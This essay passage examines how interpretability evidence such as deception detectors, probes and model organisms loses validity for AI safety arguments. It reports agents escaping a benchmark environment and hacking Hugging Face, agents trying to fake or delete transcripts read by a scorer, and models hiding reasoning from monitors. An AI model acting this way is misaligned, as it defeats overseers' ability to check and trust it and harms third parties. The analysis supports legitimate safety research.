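Researchers have already revised the Jacobian lens. The original lens averages over many positions in a text, weighting them equally even though some contribute mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe their improved version, which sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, fits a separate lens to each, and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat this as an early result,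 but a company that had used the original lens would have good reason to repeat its tests.

A detector that works also supports less than the company's statement suggests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence they require. An association claim is that some internal activity occurs together with a behaviour. An intervention claim is that changing the activity changes the behaviour. A counterfactual claim is about one case, for instance that the model would have refused this prompt if the activity in one layer had been different. A probe provides evidence only of association. The company can therefore say that it can detect deception from the activity at one layer in the kinds of conversation it tested, but not that the model uses this activity to deceive or that the model has no other way of deceiving.

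Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to check how often published claims go further than their evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial grading under human oversight. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used stronger wording than the method supported. This fell to 47.0% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may only mean the circuit the researchers happened to find. Overstatement was most common in papers that search for circuits, at an average of 64% of claims, and least common in applied papers, at 35%.

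The true uncertainty is wider than the 47 to 54% range. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the grading with a fixed prompt, the result was 41.9%. Seven language models that graded the same claims agreed moderately, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Joshi and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a failure rate. Strong wording may be a habit of the field, and several groups have replicated one of the papers that used it. Joshi and colleagues also looked for replications of each claim, but the replication analysis is switched off in the script that produced their statistics, so we can't tell from the study what share of the findings hold up.

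### Measuring how much the detector misses

To estimate s, the company needs conversations in which it knows the model is deceiving, and a model that seems honest doesn't provide any. Researchers therefore train stand-in models, called model organisms, to have a known unwanted behaviour, then check whether a tool can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result depends on how the model organism was made.

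The researchers trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six were applied after the model's normal training and used example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, put the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training.

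A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the different versions of a model showed it about equally often. This gave them 61 models, and they made 96 more by distillation, in which a fresh model from a different family learned the quirk from another model's outputs.

One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models but 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. Its success rate averaged 5.6% for distilled models whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. The rate was also low, at 10.8%, for models produced by the more realistic training method.

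Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that tools can detect. A distilled model learns from its teacher's more ordinary answers and doesn't acquire the trace. Adding unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks. It made the oracle less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and had little effect in the other four. Changing the order of the training examples also made little difference, though they tested this only for the quirk about cakes.

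The company could overestimate s by measuring it on easy stand-ins. Suppose it measured s = 0.9, but the true value was lower by a factor of 2.5, as the oracle's accuracy was for distilled models. Then s would really be 0.36, and the upper limit on deception would be one conversation in 1,200 instead of one in 3,000. That limit would still be useful, but nobody knows the right factor for a real tendency to deceive. The stand-ins had only about a billion parameters, and learning to mention submarines may leave very different traces from learning to deceive.

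### From the tested model to the deployed one

If a company continues training its model after the tests, a detector can fail even if the model still represents deception just as clearly. Suppose the detector reads only the first entry of a two-entry vector and raises an alarm when that entry exceeds 2. Before fine-tuning, deception produces the vector (3, 0), which sets off the alarm. If fine-tuning rotates the model's vectors by 60 degrees, deception produces (1.5, 2.6). The vector is as long as before, but the detector now reads 1.5 and doesn't raise the alarm. Steering directions and SAE unit directions can become outdated in the same way.

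Refitting the detector may solve this problem, as refitting did for the refusal direction that Armstrong and colleagues transferred between language models. A company that replaces its model may therefore be able to keep the detector's basic design, but it needs access to the new model's internals and the right kind of data, and it has to measure s again.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. A safety argument that relies on one particular feature may therefore be hard to reproduce even if the model hasn't changed.

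Some newer tools are built for a single model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one made of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model being studied. One turns a vector of that model's internal activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

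Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate recovery but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods. A later Claude model would need its own pair of language models and new checks. The training procedure, which had already worked on three Claude models, carries over more easily than the findings.

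Szablewski and colleagues' results also changed when they repeated their experiment with Google's Gemma in place of OLMo, an open model whose training data are public. For some quirks, the same training methods again produced the easiest models to read, but for others the ranking of methods changed considerably. Their best results also generally required comparing the altered model with its original version. A company that has fine-tuned a model can make this comparison, but a model trained from scratch often has no natural counterpart.

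### Behaviour on new inputs

Even a model that is never retrained will meet inputs that the tests didn't cover. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 tiny transformers that classified strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, such as `(())`, and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `(()`. A model could therefore get every training answer right by checking the nesting or by just counting. The two rules disagree about strings such as `)(`, which has one bracket of each kind but closes before it opens. The researchers kept all such strings out of the training data.

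The models were all at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of strings, but on the new kind some followed the nesting rule and others counted. A few of the simplest models based their answers only on the first bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues think it was left over from an early stage of training. It had no detectable effect on familiar strings but determined the answers on new ones. If a language model had a leftover rule like this, the company might never discover it from its 10,000 test conversations.

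Looking inside a model could help predict behaviour that its accuracy on familiar data didn't reveal. Some of the models had an attention head that, on familiar strings, distinguished from all others the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. These models usually followed the rule on the new strings. A similar approach worked for 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

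But a head whose presence predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule didn't necessarily help the model do so. Violation-detecting heads always gave more attention to positions that break the rule. Li and colleagues made attention uniform in models with these heads, and the models did worse on the new strings, as expected. Sign-matching heads attended to those positions only if the string's last position also broke the rule, and otherwise attended to the rest. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, yet making their attention uniform improved their accuracy, so the heads had been lowering it. On the new strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads instead consistently attended to the positions that broke the rule.

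Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across the models, the effect on familiar strings correlated at just 0.24 with the effect on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup parts of the network take over on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A company that switches off a suspected deception mechanism and sees no change in its tests might conclude that the mechanism does nothing, but on this evidence, that conclusion could easily be wrong in a new setting.

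The experiment is better evidence that such failures are possible than of how common they are. The models were tiny, and Li and colleagues could tell which heads predicted which rule only because they had trained hundreds of models on the same task. A company with one large model can't use this method for deception.

The evidence from larger language models is less controlled. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which probes, including some built on SAEs, failed on new kinds of data, and in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues that reports both failures to generalise and a successful deployment of probes for monitoring models in production. A probe may therefore be useful in one setting even if it is unreliable in others.

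Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, note that researchers often test interpretation methods on only a handful of very specific examples. They would require evidence from at least dozens of varied tasks before anyone relies on a method outside its original setting. Since no method will work everywhere, they also want researchers to use these wider tests to identify where a method works and where it doesn't. For the deception detector, this would mean listing the settings in which the company had measured s.

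### What the finding has to do with the harm

A result can also stop supporting a safety argument when researchers change their minds about what it means, as happened with the 2018 texture experiment. For example, a company might build a lie detector using examples it collected by instructing the model to lie. The detector might then respond to the instruction, or to the model playing a role, and miss lies the model tells on its own. The company's measurements would still be correct, but they would no longer support its claim about deception.

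Claims that a model lacks some ability or tendency are especially hard to support. Joshi and colleagues explain that if changing one component changes a behaviour, other components may also be able to produce it. In their example, an experiment shows that adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests. This doesn't establish that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the direction will work against new jailbreaks. Similarly, a detector that finds one mechanism for deception doesn't rule out others.

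Not every harmful action involves deception. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent could plan such an attack openly in its written reasoning without setting off a working detector for lies, so evidence that a model does not deceive would not be enough to show that it is safe.

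Some of the agents also tried to mislead the scorer they expected to read their transcripts, by looking for ways to fake, edit or delete them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, discusses an investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. These transcripts were the investigators' main evidence, so the incident is also a reason to want checks on a model that don't depend on what it writes.

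### Monitors in production

One way to keep evidence up to date is to run the detector continuously on the model and inputs that people use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now does something similar, with production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

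The monitors are part of a wider change in the team's work. The team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

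Part of the reason is that another kind of evidence, the model's written reasoning, may be getting weaker. Developers can often catch problems by reading it, but only if the model writes down the steps that matter. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down those steps. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

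Running a detector constantly reduces the risk that the company tested the wrong model or the wrong inputs. But a lack of alarms is weak evidence if nobody knows how much deception the detector misses. The company can estimate this by adding test conversations with known deception, though the estimate again depends on how realistic those stand-ins are. The company also has to keep the detector running. OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the first signs of the July attack more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

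### Models that nobody can test again

When a better tool casts doubt on an old result, researchers may be unable to repeat the test because the model is no longer available. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the July incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. It was a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended for production. Henry notes that the published reports don't describe anyone examining its internals during or after the attack.

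Retired commercial models cause a similar problem for outside researchers. Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, repeated an earlier study of how well GPT models find security flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. OpenAI had scheduled the versions from the original study for shutdown in 2026. They confirmed the original result that GPT-4 found most of the flaws but raised many false alarms. Gemma-3 showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised fewer false alarms but missed many more flaws.

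Their study concerns behaviour, which outsiders can test while a company offers access to the model. Testing the internals also requires the weights, which companies don't release for models such as GPT-4. A developer could keep the weights, the detector and the original test data after it retires a model, so that someone can repeat the tests if a better tool appears. Otherwise, doubts about the old result may be impossible to settle, and they will also apply to any later safety argument that relies on it.

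### Rules for reassessment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains rules for when evidence about a model needs updating. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign and whose models could pose the most serious risks must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider those risks acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. For the company with the deception detector, these could include the events in the table of premises above.

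The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. They also include developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests or substantially improve testing methods, so a new interpretability tool could in principle require a new assessment even if the model is unchanged. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

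Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

The code sometimes allows evidence from one model to count for another. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed a full assessment if three conditions are met. The developer must expect the new model to have no materially different ways of causing serious harm. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of relevant capabilities. And the developer must know of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

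Matching test scores are a reasonable basis for reusing evidence about what a model can do, but a poor one for reusing evidence from an internal detector. Szablewski and colleagues' models showed a given quirk about equally often, yet the quirk was much easier to find with tools in some models than in others. Two assistants could likewise get the same scores on every test of behaviour while the company's detector worked on only one of them. Before relying on the detector for the second assistant, the company would have to measure s on that assistant too.

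### Why there is no single half-life

Some interpretability work stays valid for a long time, so discarding all of it with each new model would be wasteful. Occlusion still works on vision-language models, and the proof about guided backpropagation in random networks will always be true of those networks. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument for mathematical guarantees about which internal variables a method can recover. These guarantees apply to models of any size if their assumptions are met.

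Negative results about methods can last just as long. The experiment by Heap and colleagues showed that readable SAE units alone don't prove that a model has learned something, and no later model can change that. Such results may be the most durable evidence in the field, because one sound counterexample refutes a general claim.

A negative result about a model is much less durable than a positive one. For example, the curve detectors that seemed to be missing from InceptionV1 turned out to exist. Li and colleagues warn that seeing no effect from switching off a mechanism is only weak evidence that the mechanism doesn't matter. "This model does not deceive" is also a claim that something is absent, so a better tool or a new kind of input could overturn it.

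It might still seem useful to estimate a half-life, the time after which half of all interpretability findings no longer hold. If a share q of findings survives for t years and they fail at a constant rate, the half-life is

h = t / log₂(1/q)

Suppose researchers published 100 findings seven years ago, and ten have since been retested, of which five failed. Counting only the retested findings, the fraction that still hold is q = 0.5, which gives a half-life of seven years. Assuming that the other 90 all hold gives q = 0.95 and a half-life of about 95 years. The half-life could also be below seven years if the untested findings would fail more often than the tested ones.

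A few famous cases can't settle how long interpretability evidence stays valid, because researchers tend to retest findings that are influential or already in doubt. What should count as a failure is also unclear. The texture bias finding, for example, could be said to have failed when networks with a strong shape bias appeared, when researchers first questioned the test, or when they questioned the original explanation.

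How long interpretability evidence stays valid depends on whether the model or its use changes. A company's evidence could last for years if the company never changes the model and people use it only for one narrow task. If the company lets the same model browse the web and run code, the evidence could be out of date the next day.
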